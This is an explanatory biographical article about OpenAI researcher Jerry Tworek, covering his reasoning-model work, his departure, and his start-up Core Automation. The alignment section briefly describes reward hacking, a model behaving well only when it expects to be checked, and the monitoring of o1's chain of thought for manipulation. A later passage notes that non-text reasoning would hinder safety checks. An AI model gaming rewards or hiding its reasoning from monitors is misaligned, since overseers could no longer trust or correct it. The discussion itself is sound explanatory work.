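OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Ashvin Nair, a core contributor to o1, in Web Directions' *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* that a software engineering agent had been a goal for the whole company in 2025, and that many people contributed. Because Tworek led the reasoning research, he very likely played a substantial part in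 o3 and GPT-5, but no published credit found so far separates his share from other contributors'.

Tworek gave his view of the sequence in the October 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast. The show's summary describes o1 as a technology demonstration that was good at puzzles, o3 as the shift to using tools, and GPT-5 as roughly "o3.1". In Kowalski's retelling, Tworek came to trust reasoning models fully only with o3, because it could use tools and outside information and kept searching for an answer.

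An early outside test fits his description of o1. In *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, Understanding AI's reviewer found it surprisingly hard to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. For example, o1 correctly answered that 20 pairs of six-sided dice cannot add up to 250, since their maximum total is 240.

According to Kowalski, Tworek also said that longer reasoning tends to give better answers but that most users dislike waiting. OpenAI therefore let users choose how much reasoning the models did. In internal tests, models could work on a problem for half an hour, an hour or longer.

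### Pretraining plus reinforcement learning

Tworek said reinforcement learning alone could not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kowalski reports him as saying that pretraining and reinforcement learning need each other, and that later systems would add further components while keeping both. The multiplication example shows why reinforcement learning needs pretraining. A model that had never seen arithmetic would fail all eight attempts, every reward would be zero, and it would learn nothing.

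For the other half, Tworek turned to GPT-4. By Kowalski's account, OpenAI's staff were disappointed with the model after its initial training because its longer answers lost coherence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgments of its answers, fixed the problem. Kowalski adds that this produced the "ChatGPT moment", but ChatGPT came out four months before GPT-4, so he has probably confused two separate stories.

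Tworek thought the method could extend to any field where someone can evaluate a result and turn the evaluation into a reward, even if answers are not simply right or wrong. He compared pretraining to making steel and reinforcement learning to making semiconductors, where many more things can go wrong. He also said that DeepSeek's publication of GRPO helped American laboratories without advanced reinforcement learning programmes train reasoning models sooner.

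One chapter of the podcast, about a university programming contest, is titled "Winning ICPC World Finals Without Specific Training". Kowalski attributes the win to the researchers' long habit of testing reinforcement learning ideas on programming puzzles. If that is right, "without specific training" should mean only that OpenAI did not prepare a special model for the contest, as it had done when it made o1-ioi. The phrase is weak evidence that the skill came from training on unrelated subjects.

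After leaving OpenAI, Tworek came to doubt that scaling up this method would be enough, since the resulting models don't learn from their failures.

### Alignment as a reinforcement learning problem

The podcast spent less than two minutes on alignment, the task of making a model act as intended. According to Kowalski, Tworek argued that alignment is essentially a reinforcement learning problem. In his view, a model has to understand its actions and their consequences well enough to choose correctly, and the work never ends because human values change along with civilisation.

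The o1 announcement offers some support for this. OpenAI taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. On StrongREJECT, which tests how well a model resists tricks meant to get its help with something harmful, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o.

"Reward hacking", also mentioned in the same announcement, is when a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. A checker can grade an answer to 17 × 24 by comparing it with 408, but nobody has a comparable answer key for honesty or good judgment. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked would earn the same reward as one that would behave well anyway.

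OpenAI responded to this difficulty partly by limiting its use of reinforcement learning. It decided not to train o1's chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, because it wanted to read the text for signs that the model was manipulating someone. Rewarding acceptable-looking thoughts could have made the text useless for this purpose. Tworek could reasonably count this decision as part of designing the training well. But it means that the hard part of alignment is deciding what to reward and checking whether the reward worked, and a better learning algorithm doesn't solve either problem.

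On his homepage, Tworek calls himself a "Very cautious AI optimist". He writes that AI may help solve many of civilisation's problems "if we play our cards right", and may also help people understand what it means to be human.

### His titles

Accounts of Tworek's rank at OpenAI disagree mainly over when he became a vice president. *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026) dates the promotion to 2022 but opens by calling him OpenAI's "research lead". He may instead have been a research lead from about 2022 and become vice president in 2025.

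| Date | Title or role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Research scientist, neural program synthesis | The Org |
| March 2023 | Code lead for GPT-4's reinforcement learning (project role) | GPT-4 credits |
| September 2024 | Overall leader of o1's reasoning research (project role) | OpenAI |
| August 2025 or later | Research lead | Tworek |
| October 2025 | Vice president of research | The MAD Podcast |
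| January 2026 | Vice president of research, on leaving | TrendForce |

The later date has better support. The first dated source to call him vice president is the October 2025 podcast, and his homepage, which he had updated that August to include GPT-5, still listed him as "research lead". Panda's date rests on a single sentence written more than three years after the supposed promotion. Tworek was also not among o1's executive leaders in 2024, but this is only weak evidence for the later date because OpenAI did not explain who qualified.

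This evidence does not establish the month, or with certainty the year, in which he became vice president, though he certainly held that title by October 2025. "Research lead" may describe his work rather than his formal rank, in which case he could have held both titles at once. When he became research lead is even less certain, because the homepage shows him in that role only in 2025.

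## Departure from OpenAI and the founding of Core Automation

Tworek told his team on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. In his memo, which he also posted on X, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". A few days later he recorded an interview with the podcast Core Memory, released on 22 January. The episode description, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), says he found it hard to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI became more conservative, and that he thought the other large AI companies had also become more conservative.

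The Decoder reported his reasons in more detail. He said that companies compete to have the best model and must always look strong to keep their users and justify their spending on chips. In his view, fixed team responsibilities make it difficult to do research that crosses team boundaries, and pay is so high ("pretty crazy these days") that researchers fear losing their jobs and prefer quick, safe results. On advertising in ChatGPT, he said, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models."

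Tworek also complained that the big laboratories were all improving the same transformer technology, and that most users could not tell their products apart. He returned to this a week later on another podcast, Unsupervised Learning. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarises that interview, but it appears to be machine-written and is reliable only for the gist. According to the summary, customers can switch models at any time, so a laboratory that spends a year on something new may lose them to rivals that kept improving the old method. Tworek compared the result to commercial airliners, which all look alike because economics pushes every maker towards the same design.

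Airliners may also look alike because the shape is a good one. The large companies also haven't stopped exploring. Ali Behrouz, a researcher at Google, works on new architectures for continual learning, according to Poddtoppen's *Nested Learning*, a podcast listing. His project suggests that some researchers at large companies can do such work, though it doesn't show how much computing power Google gives it.

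Tworek blamed OpenAI for letting Google catch up, saying it had started ahead and then moved too slowly. He praised Anthropic for its coding models, which it had built with a smaller team and less computing power. According to Stellar Moments, he attributed that success to focus. His explanation supports doing one thing well, but it offers little evidence about whether a new architecture would succeed.

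### The dispute with Jakub Pachocki

Press reports based on unnamed sources describe a more personal conflict. According to a Wired headline reproduced in Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, OpenAI sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over research direction. On 3 February the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had turned down Tworek's requests for more computing power and staff. It also gave Pachocki's reasons, reporting that he disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model architecture was more promising.

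These accounts agree with Tworek's on the main point, that he wanted to do research OpenAI would not support as much as he wanted, but they differ on the cause. Tworek publicly blamed competition, company structure and pay, while the newspapers' sources described a decision that went against him. Both could be true, and Tworek may have preferred not to criticise a former colleague in public.

Pachocki's reported objections were scientific, and he knew the field well as one of the seven people credited with leading the reasoning research for o1. A laboratory has a limited number of chips, so computing power for an untested architecture has to come from work on one that is still improving. Refusing Tworek could have been sensible even if his idea eventually works. But the same argument can be made next year, and a laboratory that always accepts it will never try ideas that take a long time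 to produce results.

The Financial Times described his departure as part of a wider shift of resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to a summary in TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). This explanation differs from a scientific disagreement, but both could have contributed. ChatGPT's needs may have made computing power scarce, and Pachocki's judgment may have decided which research received less of it. The newspaper drew on ten current and former employees, but its report covered several departures, so not all ten necessarily knew about the dispute.

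### What changed his mind about AGI

Tworek once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 he believed AGI also required continual learning and multimodal perception, the ability to take in images and sound as well as text. He still expected AGI by 2029. Stellar Moments' summary of the Core Memory episode gives his range as 2026 to 2029.

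ITBear's *离开大厂后，两位大模型核心人物押注新架构，探索AGI新可能* (2026), an unsigned Chinese article about Tworek and his co-founder Rohan Anil, gives the fullest account of Tworek's change of mind. It says he had thought AGI might arrive in 2025. The models' test scores kept rising, but this progress did not fully carry over into reliable performance outside the laboratory, and the models still struggled with changing problems that nobody had clearly defined in advance. When a model gets stuck, a user can paste in the error message or rephrase the request, but the failure leaves no lasting change in the model.

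His forecast also depends on an unusual definition of AGI. AI companies often define it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. ITBear reports that Tworek asks instead whether a system could maintain and extend its abilities if people stopped training new models. A system could meet the companies' definition without meeting his, so his later date doesn't imply slow progress in mathematics or programming. He expects transformers to keep improving and to take over more knowledge work.

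### Learning after release

Current models can adapt after release in two ways, and ITBear explains why Tworek finds neither sufficient. The first is putting new information into the context, the text that the model reads before it answers. This is quick and leaves the network unchanged, but the context has limited space. A programming assistant has to compress its context after a long session, and it may lose what it learned when the user starts a new session.

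The second is fine-tuning, which changes the network itself by training it further on new data. It usually takes a lot of data and computation, and it tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A model with only two adjustable values can show why this happens. Suppose it predicts whether a command will work in a piece of software, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Its prediction is *a* for the command, plus *b* if the user has version 2 of the software. It has learned from version 1 that the command works, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

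Version 2 then removes the command. The model predicts *a* + *b* = 1, but the right answer is 0. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each value in proportion to its effect on the error. Here *a* and *b* have equal effects, so both fall by 0.5, to *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5. The prediction for version 2 is now correct, but the one for version 1 has dropped from 1 to 0.5 even though version 1 has not changed.

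The values *a* = 1 and *b* = −1 would have been right for both versions. Training didn't find them because the new data contained no examples from version 1, so nothing penalised losing the old knowledge. In a large network, each value contributes to many skills, and an update that improves one skill can disturb the others in the same way.

One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If training alternates between the two versions and fully corrects each error in turn, the error left on version 1 halves with each pass, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and approaches zero. But this requires keeping the old data and paying to train on it again, which is much of what laboratories already do when they release a new model.

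Tworek wants a third way, meta-learning, in which a model learns how to learn. At the inner level of training, the model changes itself in response to new experience. The outer level adjusts the rule for making those changes so that the model then does well on both new and old tasks. In the example, a rule trained on many software upgrades could learn to put the whole correction on *b* and reach *a* = 1, *b* = −1 in one step. ITBear says the aim is to build this ability into the architecture, but gives no algorithm.

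Other researchers are trying different methods. Behrouz's nested learning updates different layers of a network at different rates, so that some can adapt quickly while others preserve core knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident than most. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" using ideas from his continual backprop algorithm. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so, like Tworek, he has a commercial interest in being right.

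Instability during training is another obstacle. Stellar Moments reports Tworek as saying that training is fragile, and that without constant effort to keep it stable it breaks down and produces a bad model. A laboratory can abandon a failed training run and go back to a saved copy, but a model that learns while people are using it could go wrong in front of them. Developers would also learn less from safety tests before release, because the model would keep changing afterward.

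### Replacing pretraining and reinforcement learning

Core Automation says it is developing learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. This goes further than Tworek's view in October 2025, when he expected later systems to keep both methods and add new components. Either he changed his mind within about six months or the company's announcement was bolder than his own view.

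According to ITBear, Tworek still considers reinforcement learning important, but only one way to learn from experience. It relies on many parallel attempts, each with a reward. He suggests that learning to kick a football is something like this, whereas learning mathematics is more about understanding ideas, compressing them and reorganising what one knows. Some feedback also comes very late, and some tasks have no single right answer. He wants a broader method that can choose how to learn from each kind of experience.

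Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, argues that adding reinforcement learning after pretraining may not work efficiently because the two have different goals and use computers differently. He would start from the final task and design the whole process together, including the hardware.

According to early reports on its fundraising, the company aimed to build models that need 100 times less training data. OpenAI trained Codex on 100 billion tokens of code, for example, so a hundredfold reduction would mean producing a model of the same quality with 1 billion. This would matter most where data is scarce, such as in a company's private software or a new field of science. It would not necessarily make training 100 times cheaper, since the new method might need much more computation per token.

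The Decoder reported an estimate from another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, that current models need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much data as a person to learn the same things. If that is roughly right, a hundredfold improvement would still leave models 1,000 to 10,000 times less data-efficient than humans.

### Successors to the transformer

Anil's main objection to the transformer concerns depth, the number of calculations it can do in sequence before it must produce output. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one.

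Reasoning models get around this by writing a chain of thought. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens performs about 100,000 layer calculations before it answers. But the model writes tokens one at a time, which makes hard questions slow and expensive to answer. ITBear reports that Anil considers chain of thought a patch on the architecture. He wants a model that does deeper calculations in fewer steps, perhaps by exploring several possibilities at once or adjusting how much computation it uses for each problem.

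He also suggests that a model might reason in some form other than text. This could be faster, but it would make safety checks harder because people would have much less to read. OpenAI, for instance, wanted to be able to check o1's chain of thought for signs of manipulation.

The founders don't expect the transformer to disappear soon. According to ITBear, one reason is that transformer products already earn money that can pay for the next round of training, while a rival design has to match them before it earns anything. Anil adds that a theoretically better architecture has no practical value if it runs badly on real hardware.

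### The automated laboratory

When it launched, Core Automation said it wanted to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research. Its plan is for AI agents to write code, run experiments, organise the results and help find faults, while people propose hypotheses, interpret the results and decide what to try next. According to ITBear, the founders want each researcher to be able to do more, and don't expect AI to make every discovery on its own in the near term.

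Fast experiments matter because an architecture involves a huge number of possible choices. Tworek considers one useful architecture experiment a day to be a good pace and hopes eventually to run ten or even hundreds a day.

More experiments also produce more designs that look better only by luck, as happens when trading researchers test many rules. According to AGI House, Tworek said at an event in summer 2026 that checking the work becomes the bottleneck as agents produce more ideas and experiments than people can inspect. He also thought fixed tests were losing their value and that the real test was whether a system kept improving in actual use.

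In January, however, he recommended that researchers run fewer experiments and think harder about them, according to a summary by Stellar Moments. If the summary is accurate, the automated laboratory will have to show that it can run more experiments without reducing the thought given to each.

### Founders, funding and current position

Core Automation was looking for investors early in 2026 and launched publicly in April. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*, which draws on Business Insider, names Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, as a reported founder alongside Tworek. ITBear names Anil as co-founder. Axios names only Tworek as a founder but says the company has hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

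Core Automation first sought to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, according to AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, which cites the technology publication The Information. It then reportedly raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which would give the investors about a tenth of the company. *Core Automation*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firms Spark Capital and Accel as reported investors.

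By May the company was in early talks to raise more money at a valuation of about $4 billion. The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* says Tworek had founded it six weeks earlier, but that conflicts with fundraising reports from the start of the year. The six weeks probably run from the public launch.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Amount | Sought or raised |
|---|---|---|---|
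| Early in the year | First fundraising reports | $500 million to $1 billion | Sought |
| By May | First round, at a $1 billion valuation | $100 million | Reportedly raised |
| May | Talks at a valuation of about $4 billion | $300 million to $500 million | Sought |
| 13 August | Axios report on a US securities filing | Up to $500 million | Sought |

Only the $100 million counts as money raised. The August filing may well be for the round discussed in May, since both have the same upper limit. Adding the two amounts could therefore count one round twice. The $4 billion valuation was a target in early talks, and there are no known reports that investors agreed to it.

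No model, research paper or test result from Core Automation has become public, so its claims about continual learning and data efficiency are still aims.

The AGI House newsletter identified Tworek as chief executive of Core Automation shortly before 1 August 2026. Axios described him as the company's founder on 13 August, and there are no known later reports that his position has changed.
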